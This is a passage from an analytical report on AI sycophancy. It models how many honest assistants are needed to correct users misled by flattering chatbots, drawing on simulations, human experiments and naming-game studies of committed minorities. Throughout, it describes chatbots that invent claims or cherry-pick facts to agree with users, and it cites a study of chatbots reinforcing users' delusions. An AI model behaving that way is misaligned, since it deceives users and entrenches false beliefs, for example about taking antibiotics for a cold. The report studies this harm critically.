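With an honest share of 20%, equal trust and honest answers that are right 60% of the time, the tipping point is 47.5%. A single misleading answer lowers the user's belief from 50% to 40%, below the tipping point. If honest answers are right 90% of the time, the tipping point falls to 40%, but a user who thinks answers are that reliable also reacts more strongly to each one, and a single misleading answer lowers her belief from 50% to 10%.

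The next table shows how often someone who starts undecided ends up permanently convinced of the falsehood if she trusts all answers equally and keeps asking.

| Honest share | Tipping point, *q* = 0.6 | Ends up convinced of the falsehood | Tipping point, *q* = 0.9 | Ends up convinced of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 46% | 43% |
| 20% | 48% | 44% | 40% | 36% |
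| 50% | 40% | 31% | 10% | 7% |

The 44% figure for a 20% honest share closely matches Konigsberg's simulation. A small honest minority therefore helps undecided people somewhat, but most of those who would have been misled still are.

The man with the cold gives an 80% probability that the antibiotics will help, so his *p* is 20%. Suppose one in five of the answers he gets is honest, honest answers are right 90% of the time and he trusts every answer equally. If he keeps asking, he has a 33% chance of ending up convinced of the truth. That is more than double the 15% chance he would have with only sycophantic assistants, but he will probably still end up wrong. For his next answer to move him neither toward nor away from the truth on average, he would have to trust honest answers three times as much as the others.

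His real position is probably worse, because the model's users sometimes voice the less likely view, and sycophantic assistants then argue against their main belief. The man mentions the answer he expects every time, so every sycophantic reply supports the antibiotics. With equal trust, he needs an honest share of 56% from the start, the same as someone who is almost certain. Neutral questions would improve his chances, since they give a sycophantic assistant nothing to agree with.

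Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, also find a tipping point, but they model the user differently. Her log-odds change continuously, and her own scepticism pulls her back towards her usual view. The opposing force is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. Below a critical value of that product, her scepticism keeps her from being trapped. Above it, she settles into one of two extreme beliefs, and only strong enough outside evidence can dislodge her. The effect of this evidence depends on its quality and the weight she gives it, much as the effect of honest answers depends on *q* and *r*. Mild sycophancy does less harm in this model than in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the user has no scepticism to pull her back. Ghosh and colleagues have not fitted either force to data on real people, so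 their critical value can't be converted into a percentage of honest answers.

### A sycophant that never lies

Many developers try to keep chatbots from inventing claims, for example by having them look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues tested how much this would help by simulating a factual sycophant, a chatbot that reports whichever of two facts better supports the user's opinion. False certainty was less common than with a chatbot that could lie, but it still rose with the rate of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

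A factual sycophant, which cannot lie, sometimes has to contradict the user. If she says that vaccines are dangerous and both of the day's facts point to safety, the chatbot must report one of them. In the simulations, this happens 36% of the time when she voices the falsehood. The expected change in belief is therefore much less harmful for someone nearly certain of the falsehood, and with equal trust the honest share she needs falls from 83% to 58%. Among users who start undecided and get no honest answers, about 15% would eventually become 99% certain of the falsehood, compared with half of those whose chatbot can lie.

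The improvement shrinks as the chatbot gets more facts to choose from. The required share rises to 74% with three facts and 81% with five, which is almost as high as for a chatbot that invents things. An assistant with access to the whole internet can usually find something true that supports the user, such as an account of someone whose cold cleared up two days after taking antibiotics.

Strong evidence limits a chatbot's freedom to choose facts that suit the user. If each fact points to the truth 90% of the time and the chatbot has two to choose from, both will favour the truth in 81% of rounds. A factual sycophant would then push even a user convinced of a falsehood towards the truth on average, without any honest systems. So restricting assistants to true statements helps most when almost all the evidence agrees, and least when the evidence is mixed and abundant. Ghosh and colleagues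 find that better sources can counteract a chatbot that invents things, but that cherry-picked facts are harder to counter because the selection itself feeds the user's belief back to her.

### When the user knows that some answers are sycophantic

The user described so far takes every answer at face value. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She might have learned this from a news report or a warning label. At first she considers every rate of sycophancy equally likely. After each reply, she revises both her estimate of that rate and her opinion on vaccines.

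The informed user was much less likely to become certain of the falsehood, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards it became rarer again, because a chatbot that almost always agrees is easy to detect. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect and provides enough good information to keep the user's trust.

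Informed users appear even safer in Konigsberg's replication, where fewer than 0.2% of them were certain of the falsehood at any rate of sycophancy. The two results are compatible. Konigsberg measured beliefs after 50 rounds in 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, while Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 and counted anyone who became certain at any point in 100 rounds. A small increase in a rare event could easily show up only in the larger simulation.

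However, when most replies were sycophantic, the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' study typically avoided a false belief without finding the truth. They stayed near even odds because they had correctly concluded that the chatbot was a poor source. If one reply in five was honest, the replies did contain information about the truth, but the users had trouble extracting it.

A person who consults both honest and sycophantic systems could in principle use disagreement to find the truth. A sycophantic system that can invent claims never contradicts the user, so any reply that contradicts her must be honest. Suppose she knows that 20% of answers are honest and that these are right 90% of the time. A contradiction should then multiply her odds that she is wrong by 9, as much as if she had known the answer was honest. An agreeing answer is probably sycophantic and should multiply her odds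 that she is right by only about 1.2. On the log-odds scale, disagreement moves her about 12 times as far as agreement, even though she doesn't know beforehand which systems are honest. With this weighting, answers move her toward the truth on average, whatever she currently believes, so any positive honest share is enough for her to reach it eventually.

Learning the truth this way is slow when honest answers are often wrong. If they are right only 60% of the time, as in the simulations, an undecided user would be about 70% sure of the truth after 100 questions. Chandra and colleagues' users also had to estimate the rate of sycophancy, so it isn't surprising that they learned little in 100 rounds. If honest answers were right 90% of the time, the undecided user would be 99% sure after between 18 and 35 questions.

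The method fails if other systems disagree for bad reasons. Users would mistake a "wet blanket" assistant, which discourages people by reflex, for an honest one. A factual sycophant also contradicts users whenever it has no supporting facts to offer, so disagreement no longer proves that a reply is honest. When Chandra and colleagues paired the factual sycophant with the informed user, false certainty was significantly above the baseline whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The factual sycophant misled informed users more often than the chatbot that could lie, probably because its selection of facts was harder to detect.

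### When the user can identify the honest source

A person who knows which system is honest can ignore the rest. In the formula, *r* becomes so large that the required share falls to zero. She eventually learns the truth however strongly she believed the falsehood and however many sycophantic answers she gets, though the time this takes can vary.

If honest answers are right 60% of the time, each one adds 0.08 on average to the user's log-odds of the truth. Going from even odds to 99% confidence takes a gain of 4.6, or about 57 honest answers. If the answers are right 90% of the time, each adds about 1.76 and she needs about three. Someone who starts out 99% sure of the falsehood needs twice the gain, which takes about 113 answers at 60% accuracy or five at 90%. If only one answer in 20 is honest, a user who starts at even odds would have to ask about 50 questions at 90% accuracy but over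 1,100 at 60%. So a small share of honest systems can be useful in practice if they are highly accurate, but is enough only in theory if they are barely accurate.

A user can find an honest system without knowing the right answers. The test described earlier, in which a user states opposite beliefs in fresh conversations, will usually reveal a sycophantic one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a similar test in which the user leans only slightly each way, but neither test measures *q*.

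### Whether people learn whom to trust

People might also learn from experience which systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. In the third, students first answered 30 questions alone and then got advice on five of them from an AI assistant. For the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer, which students had given with an average confidence of 95%.

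Among students who discussed the questions with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each one, the assistant with a good record talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the one with a bad record. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment on questions the students were unsure about, assistants with perfect and terrible records were about equally persuasive without feedback, at 90% and 89%. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors.

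These results give a rough estimate of *r*. With feedback, the assistant with the good record shifted students' confidence by 61 points and the other by 24, a ratio of about 2.5. By the earlier formula, a convinced person would need an honest share of 67% if honest answers are right 60% of the time, or 33% if they are right 90% of the time. Without feedback, the ratio was no higher than 1. The estimate is rough because points of confidence are not log-odds and the students had seen just four earlier answers.

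The bad assistant also wasn't sycophantic. It agreed with students' first answers on two of the four early questions and disagreed on the other two, so they couldn't have noticed a pattern of agreement. Jones and colleagues therefore show that people are bad at judging an adviser's accuracy without feedback, but leave open whether people would notice an adviser that always agreed with them. Each student also had only one assistant, so nobody could compare an honest assistant with a dishonest one.

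Honest answers may have an advantage even before an assistant has a track record. On the first question, which students were always confident about, assistants that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. The advantage disappeared on questions where students were unsure. People can apparently recognise a good argument when they know something about the subject, but they tend to ask for advice about subjects they don't know.

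### What one dissenting voice does in a panel

People who see several answers side by side can notice disagreement at once. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested a situation similar to that of the man with five assistants by having 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents at a time. In one group, two agents supported the participant throughout and the third dissented. On factual questions, these participants changed their opinions the least and the most slowly, while those who faced three opposing agents changed theirs the most.

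This suggests that most people don't give a lone dissenter close to 12 times the weight of a supporter. But some participants discounted the two supporters as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent, and they moved towards it when its arguments were easier to check. The dissenting agent opposed whatever the participant believed, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily an improvement.

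In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured accuracy. Participants predicted things like a person's income from a short profile, saw the predictions of one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. In panels of three, one dissenting model greatly reduced the influence of the other two. The table shows how participants responded when their first answer differed from the majority's.

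| Task | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | With one dissenter | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | With one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people much better at resisting bad advice but much worse at accepting good advice. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to keep their own answer, without working out who was right. In this experiment, the dissenter took the participant's side against the majority. When most assistants are sycophantic, the majority sides with the user, and a user who is wrong will stay wrong if he responds to disagreement the same way. The man with the cold could see four assistants agree with him and one disagree, conclude that the question is open, and take the antibiotics.

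Real people sometimes change their minds after a single contrary answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports a 2025 experiment in which people switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of cases, while in another 28.7% the AI's agreement strengthened what they already believed. These are shares of all cases, so they don't show whether one disagreeing answer has more effect than one agreeing one.

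### Where the calculation is likely to be wrong

The thresholds of 57 and three honest answers assume that each answer is independent evidence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot draws new facts each round, but an honest assistant asked the same question again will mostly repeat itself. If it has a fixed wrong answer to one question in ten, asking it a hundred times can't justify more than 90% confidence. Several honest systems trained on similar data could also share the same mistake.

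A chatbot's answers also depend on its earlier answers in the same conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a longer effect, which halved after about two and a half of its later messages and was the largest influence over time. These are statistical patterns in an unusual group of users, and they don't prove causation. Still, they suggest that a person who wants a second opinion should start a new conversation, preferably with another system.

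The model also allows only two possible answers. When there are more, a reply that refutes one false belief may not rule out several others. This happened in the number-sequence experiment, where people lost confidence in their rule more often than they found the right one. A user could then move from one false belief to another and take longer to reach the truth than the model predicts.

These calculations hold *h* and *r* fixed, but both would probably change during a conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. Something similar could happen to a person with several assistants. As she grows surer of a falsehood, an honest system contradicts her more often, so she trusts it less and has more reason to stop using it. Her share of honest systems would then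 fall while the share she needs rises.

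## How a committed minority can change a population's convention

A person whose AI assistants never correct her may still hear the truth from somebody else. If the few people who get honest answers could persuade the people they talk to, and those people could persuade others, a very small share of honest AI systems might be enough for a whole population. Two well-known results seem to support this hope. In a mathematical model, about 10% of a population converted the rest, and in an experiment, about 25% did.

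Both results concern a committed minority, whose members always promote the same option. Both also concern conventions, choices that are useful only because other people make them too, such as what to call an object. Whether the results apply to beliefs about facts depends on why people in these studies changed their minds.

### The naming game

The 10% figure comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which analyses a simple version of the naming game. Each member of a population knows name A, name B, or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a name to a randomly chosen listener. A speaker who knows both names picks one at random. If the listener already knows the name, both keep only that name. Otherwise, the listener learns it and then knows both. Committed members always say A and never learn B.

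Someone who knows only B therefore needs at least two encounters to switch to A. After the first, he knows both names, but if the next person he hears says B, he drops A and goes back to B. This is the most likely outcome while most people use B, so the majority's convention tends to persist.

Two equations describe the process in a very large population where anyone can meet anyone. Let *c* be the committed share, *a* and *b* the shares of uncommitted people who know only A or only B, and *m* the share who know both. In one unit of time, each person speaks once on average.

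d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *am* + 1.5*cm*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *bm* − *cb*

Encounters between the two camps leave people on each side knowing both names (−*ab*). When two people who know both names meet, they settle on A or B with equal probability (*m*²). People who know both also tend to join whichever camp they meet (*am* and *bm*). The last term in each equation is the effect of the committed members, who move people from *b* to *m* and from *m* to *a*.

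Everyone using A is always a stable outcome. If *c* is small, there is also a second one, in which most people keep using B. There, the square root of *b*, written *z*, satisfies

*z*³ − (2 − *c*/2)*z* + 1 + *c*/2 = 0

When 5% of the population is committed to A, 89% still knows only B, and fewer than 1% have switched to A. At 9.79%, 65% know only B. Just above that point, the second outcome disappears and the whole population moves to A. This threshold is the critical mass, the smallest committed minority that converts everyone else to its option.

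In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually allow even a minority below the critical mass to change the convention, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of people. Doubling the population roughly squares the time, so in a large society the change effectively never happens. Above the critical mass, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount.

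Xie and colleagues note that the American civil rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support because a group's share of the population is not the same as the share of people who campaign without wavering.

The threshold depends heavily on the rule people follow when changing their minds. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, contrasts the naming game with the voter model, in which one person copies another's choice. In the voter model, uncommitted supporters of A and B convert each other equally often, so nothing offsets the committed members' influence. In a large, well-mixed population, any committed share, however small, eventually converts everyone. Baronchelli also reports thresholds of 10% to 40% for versions of the naming game in which people differ in how committed they are.

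### Ten groups of people naming a face

The 25% figure comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a person. In each round, the software paired members at random, and both typed a name for the person in the picture. Each gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but didn't know who the partner was or what the rest of the group was doing.

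Every group soon settled on a name. Confederates of the researchers then all switched to a different one, such as "Mary", and typed it until the game ended. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and they failed each time. A few players switched but later went back, and by the final round only 6% of the other players on average used the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other players adopted their name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

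Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and none had a committed share between 21% and 25%. But a simple model of the players' behaviour gives almost the same figure. In this model, described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), each player types the name she has seen most often in her last 12 rounds. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices.

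The threshold follows from the rule. Let *C* be the committed share and *s* the share of all typed names that are the new one. Let *f*(*s*) be the probability that the new name is in the majority among 12 randomly observed names, counting a tie as half. The group can settle only where

*s* = *C* + (1 − *C*) *f*(*s*)

If *C* is 20%, this has a solution at *s* of about 21%, so fewer than 2% of the uncommitted players are using the new name at any time. When *C* passes 24.2%, that solution disappears, and the new name spreads until everyone uses it.

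The 25% threshold depends on how many rounds players remember. In the simulations, it is a little over 10% if players remember four rounds and 40% if they remember 100. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had AI agents play a similar game. Groups of 24 or 48 copies of one language model chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds. After a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

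A single agent with no history picked the letters Q and M about equally often, but groups that started with no history settled on M more often, and with some models they did so every time. A consensus on M was also usually harder to overturn than one on Q.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
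| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, while groups of Llama 2 agents gave up Q only when committed agents made up nearly half the group, and M only when they were a majority. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and a different time limit. All four models are also old. Still, the share of committed agents needed varies strikingly within a single model, even though Q is no less correct than M and earns the same reward.

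Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Indirect tipping* (2026) that a committed group can sometimes change a population's convention with fewer members if it first moves the population to an intermediate convention.

### Who talks to whom

In all the games so far, any player could be paired with any other. In real populations, some members have many more contacts than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents using choice probabilities extracted from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The agents chose between pairs of words such as "tall" and "short". In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, and the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100.

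The critical mass there depended mainly on the committed agents' positions in the network. The median critical mass across models and word pairs was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions. In a second network, with much more even connections, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%. Apart from ties, the three placements ranked in the same order in every condition.

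Much of this difference probably comes from how often the agents interact. If each interaction uses a randomly chosen link, an agent with 55 neighbours takes part in about 14 times as many interactions as one with four. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 neighbours, against about nine for the whole network, so they account for roughly 16% of all participation in interactions. A randomly placed 16% of agents also accounts for about 16%, and the least-connected 35% account for 16% to 18%. The three medians are therefore nearly equal when measured as shares of interactions. This calculation is rough, because the medians combine very different models and word pairs, but it suggests that the number of agents is the wrong measure of a committed minority. The number of honest assistants is a poor measure for the same reason, because it ignores how many answers people receive from each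 one.

The effect of a network on randomly placed minorities is less consistent. When a minority tried to overturn a consensus on the stronger word, the median threshold for GPT-4o fell from 17% when all agents could meet to 12% when each had only four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%. Some conventions collapsed without any opposition, and a few survived until every agent was committed to the alternative.

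### Conventions and facts

These games have no correct answer. Ye and Zino (2024) explain in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* that a convention is valuable mostly because other people follow it. For example, it matters little which side of a crowded pavement people walk on, as long as they all choose the same one. A player who switches to "Mary" after noticing that more of her partners are typing it has learned how to earn ten cents without learning anything about the person in the picture.

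A new street name becomes the useful one once everyone in town uses it, but antibiotics won't shorten colds however many people believe they do. A man with leftover antibiotics still has some reason to match the people around him, since disagreement can be awkward. A committed minority might therefore change what he says in company, or whether his family considers it normal to take old antibiotics, but neither change requires him to believe anything new about viruses.

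The outcome of these games also doesn't depend on which opinion is true. Swapping the labels A and B in the equations of Xie and colleagues changes nothing, so 10% committed to a falsehood would convert the population as quickly as 10% committed to the truth. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) describes the naming game as suited to opinions that are easy to switch and not "socially, culturally or morally ranked". Most of the beliefs for which honesty matters don't fit that description.

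Commitment also differs from honesty. A committed agent says A whatever the facts are. A committed assistant, for example, would tell the man to leave the antibiotics in the cupboard even after a doctor had diagnosed a bacterial infection. A listener who knows this has no reason to treat its answer as evidence for A, whereas an honest system's answer is informative because it depends on the evidence.

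### When one option is better

Truth might still have an advantage that the basic games leave out. Centola and colleagues simulated a version in which matching on one name has a higher payoff than matching on the other. A player multiplies each name's payoff by how often she has recently seen it and chooses the name with the higher result. If the new name's payoff is twice as large, she switches once she has seen it in more than four of her last 12 rounds, instead of more than six, and the critical mass falls below 10%.

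If the established name pays twice as much, she needs to see the new one more than eight times. Centola and colleagues report that a committed minority can still change the convention, and by the formula above, the threshold is about 43%. If truth had the same twofold advantage, an honest minority would need about 10% of the population, while a minority promoting a falsehood against an established truth would need more than four times that share.

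A higher payoff for matching is only a loose stand-in for evidence, though. In the simulation, a better name has no benefit for someone who is alone in using it. A true belief can spare someone with a cold a useless course of antibiotics even if nobody else shares it, but they may never notice the benefit, because the cold will clear up either way.

A population may also keep a bad consensus even when a better option is available. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (Reina, Zakir and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules for groups choosing between options of unequal quality. In both, individuals promote an option more often the better they judge it to be. Under the first rule, a listener who hears a different opinion adopts it at once. The population then moves to the better option even if everyone starts with the worse one,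 although the majority is unstable when the two are close in quality. Under the second rule, a listener who hears a different opinion becomes undecided, then adopts the next opinion they hear. This makes agreement far more stable, but it can lock the population into the worse option.

People probably follow something closer to the second rule, at least on matters they care about. In the panel experiments described earlier, a dissenting AI model weakened the majority's influence but didn't reliably lead people to the right answer. If contradiction mostly makes people doubt, the next opinion they hear matters a great deal, and in a population that is mostly wrong, they will probably hear the same error again.

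### Private reasons to keep a view

Nobody in the face-naming game had a reason to prefer the original name before the game began. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members did have preferences, which shifted gradually away from the existing norm. Each person weighed the benefit of abandoning the norm against the cost of differing from others. For 96% of the groups, a model based on that comparison correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the cost of nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived.

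Private preferences can reverse the effect of an intervention. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model in which the same intervention to promote greener behaviour can transform a group, do almost nothing or cause a backlash. The outcome depends on how burdensome the behaviour is for each person and on how people feel about doing more or less than others.

The private reasons for a factual belief include real or apparent evidence. The man took antibiotics for his last cold and recovered. He may also not want to admit that he was wrong, and sycophantic assistants can keep giving him new arguments for his plan. He still has these reasons after he meets a few people who disagree. A minority that could easily change the name he uses for a face might have no effect on his belief, even if it made up far more than a quarter of his acquaintances.

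### Two committed groups

Some people may have such strong reasons for their view that they never change their minds, and they form a committed group of their own. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks in the Presence of Competing Committed Groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012) added a second committed group to the naming game. This makes complete agreement impossible, but a large enough challenging group can still quickly win over most of the uncommitted.

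In an extension of the earlier equations, the challenger's critical mass rises from 9.8% to about 11.1% if 5% of the population is committed to the established view, and to about 12.9% if 10% is. The sudden tipping disappears when both committed groups reach √10 − 3, or about 16.23%, of the population, the figure that Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues give in a conference abstract on the same work. If the two groups are equal and larger than that, the uncommitted population stays evenly divided.

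*Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023) finds that when there are several options, small committed groups can help or hinder the largest one, depending on how many members the small groups have and how those members are divided among the options.

In the voter model, uncommitted members copy whoever they hear, so each view's long-run share of the population matches its share of the committed members. If 2% of a population is committed to the truth and 8% to a falsehood, about 20% will hold the true view in the long run. That figure rises to 29% if people who hold the true view express it 5% more often than the others express theirs, and to 84% if they express it twice as often. A committed minority outnumbered four to one can therefore spread its view to most of the population, provided that the view has a large and lasting advantage in every conversation.

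Reina and colleagues tested the effect of stubborn opponents with 100 small robots that exchanged messages and showed their choice as a red or blue light. Twenty of the robots never changed their choice, with ten fixed on red and ten on blue. Under the copying rule, the other 80 failed to reach a decision within an hour. In another run, two stubborn robots on each side kept the swarm undecided most of the time. Under the rule in which contradiction causes indecision, the swarm soon settled on one colour despite the 20 stubborn robots.

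Sycophantic assistants don't form a committed group in this sense, because they side with whoever is asking and have no shared position to defend.

### What carries over to beliefs about facts

Persistence should matter for facts as well as for conventions. In the groups where Centola and colleagues' committed minority failed to change the convention, the few players who switched names soon switched back, because most of their later partners used the old name. Similarly, a person who gets one honest answer could stop believing it if everything they hear afterwards contradicts it. An honest assistant can give the same correction to everyone who asks, as often as they ask, without tiring or giving in to the majority. But it has to persist only while the evidence supports the correction, because otherwise its answers would be no more informative than those of a committed agent that happens to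 be right.

A source's position should matter too, because people can learn only from sources they encounter. Making one of the most popular assistants honest would therefore probably do more than launching many honest ones that few people use. But a prominent position increases the influence of an inaccurate source just as much.

The percentages for conventions don't carry over to beliefs about facts. Even for conventions, the critical mass varies with people's memory, the payoffs, the network and the rule for switching. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) finds that when people talk in groups instead of pairs, committed minorities of 1% or 3% can convert everyone under some conditions. Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from real social change of 0.3% to 40%. For beliefs about facts, the required share also depends on how strong the evidence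 is, whether people can recognise it, and what they would lose by changing their minds. The face-naming experiment didn't vary any of these. A population may therefore fail to reach the truth even if 25% of its members are honest, or reach it with fewer than 10%.

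## A population in which most assistants echo their users

A sycophantic assistant is much easier for honest assistants to counter than a group committed to a falsehood, because it has no position of its own. It would agree with a man who thinks antibiotics will help his cold, and also with his sister, who doubts it. An assistant that only echoes its users leaves them believing what they already believed. If most assistants did this, a few honest ones might be the only ones pushing the population's beliefs in any direction.

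### Copying people and consulting assistants

The voter model, in which people copy one another at random, is a simple way to test this idea. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, explain that copying alone doesn't change the average share of people holding each opinion. In a finite population, everyone eventually comes to hold the same opinion by chance, and the probability that this opinion is the true one equals the share of people who believed it at the start.

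The following calculation, which adds assistants, is this report's own. Each time people reconsider a question, they consult an assistant with probability *λ* and otherwise copy a random person. A share *h* of the assistants' answers is honest, and for now these answers are always right and always believed. The rest are echoes. Copying cancels out on average and echoes change nothing, so the share of people who hold the truth, *x*, grows only when a mistaken person gets an honest answer:

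d*x*/d*t* = *λh*(1 − *x*)

Time here means how often each person has reconsidered the question. Any honest share above zero eventually corrects everyone, but a small share takes very long to do so. The table assumes that 20% of people start out right and that people consult an assistant one time in five.

| Honest share of answers | Reconsiderations needed to halve the number of mistaken people | Reconsiderations until 90% are right |
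|---|---|---|
| 1% | 347 | 1,040 |
| 5% | 69 | 208 |
| 20% | 17 | 52 |
| 50% | 7 | 21 |

If people think about leftover antibiotics once a month and 5% of assistants are honest, those assistants take more than 17 years to raise the share of people who are right from 20% to 90%.

Honest systems also make mistakes. If each honest answer is independently right with probability *q*, the share of people who are right settles at *q*, regardless of what share of the systems is honest. If all the honest systems give the same wrong answer to a question, they eventually mislead everyone, because the other assistants only echo their users.

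Real sycophantic assistants do more than echo their users, since the ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought people's choices closer together. If one in 50 of their answers corrected a mistaken user and none misled anyone, an honest share of 5% would have the same effect as a share of almost 7%.

The copying rule is a more serious weakness. Starnini and colleagues point out that changing someone's opinion often takes contact with several people. Suppose that people switch only when two others, chosen at random, both disagree with them. The majority then has an advantage, because two randomly chosen people are more likely to share the common opinion than the rare one. The equation becomes

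d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *λ*)*x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1) + *λh*(1 − *x*)

With an honest share of 5% and *λ* still at 0.2, the truth wins only if at least 49% of people already believe it. If 20% believe it at the start, that share falls to about 1%. The honest share would have to exceed 50% for the truth to win from any starting point. A critical mass therefore returns, as in the naming game, once people need more than one voice to change their minds, even though no assistant is committed to the falsehood.

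### Sources that do hold a position

Some sources promote the same claim to everyone, such as a chatbot that a company has instructed to recommend its remedy. They act like the committed members in the previous section, whom researchers also call zealots. *Opinion models, data, and politics* (2024) uses zealots to represent information sources such as politicians, newspapers and social media channels, and zealots can reasonably represent assistants too.

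If a share *f* of the answers comes from sources fixed on the falsehood, the simple copying model gives

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*[*h*(1 − *x*) − *fx*]

and the share of people who hold the truth settles at *h*/(*h* + *f*). With an honest share of 5%, this is 83% if fixed falsehoods make up 1% of answers, 50% if they make up 5%, and 20% if they make up 20%. The number of echoing assistants affects only how long the population takes to get there. An honest share of 5% can therefore be plenty in a market full of flatterers and far too little in one with a modest amount of organised misinformation.

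This is the earlier voter-model result for two committed groups, with assistants in place of people. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) derived the result for people in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*. Bhat and Redner (2019), in *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources*, found the same balance between two opposing news sources, where each source's influence depends on its persuasiveness and reach.

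The ratio is an average, and a population can stray far from it when few of its members hold fixed opinions. Mobilia and colleagues found that with one zealot on each side, every split of opinion is equally likely in the long run, however many other people there are. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) gives the example of an electorate with three leaders committed to the right answer and two to the wrong one. The average voter is right 60% of the time, and by the paper's formula, the majority of a large electorate is right about 69% of the time. Voters' errors are correlated because they listen to one another as well as to the leaders. If they listened only to the leaders, their errors would be independent and the majority would almost always be right.

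Braha and de Aguiar also let people sometimes do the opposite of what they hear. In their model, any lasting tendency to do so pushes a very large electorate towards an even split, because the leaders have tiny influence compared with the other voters. Assistants that everyone consults keep their influence as the population grows, but contrariness still limits their effect. With *λ* again at 0.2, if people react against 2% of the opinions they would otherwise have copied, an honest share of 5% with no fixed opposition brings the population to only 62% right.

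An assistant can also echo the public instead of the individual user, repeating whatever most people believe. It then keeps spreading a falsehood for as long as the falsehood is popular. If 5% of answers are honest and 95% repeat the majority view, a population that starts out mostly wrong ends up only 5% right, whereas it would eventually be entirely right if the 95% echoed individual users instead. This case matters because language models learn from what people write.

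*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a related loop in which an AI system trains on people's beliefs and people then adjust their beliefs to its output. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of some quantity, so the best possible consensus is the plain average of the estimates. When people talk mostly within their own group, they end up giving the larger group's estimates too much weight. An AI system that retrains quickly learns this distortion and reinforces it. If it retrains fast enough, no range of training weights on different people's beliefs reliably gives better results than having no AI across the plausible social networks, though such weights do exist if it retrains slowly. Separate systems trained on local or specialised knowledge do better, because an error on one topic doesn't spread to the others.

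### When mistaken people avoid honest assistants

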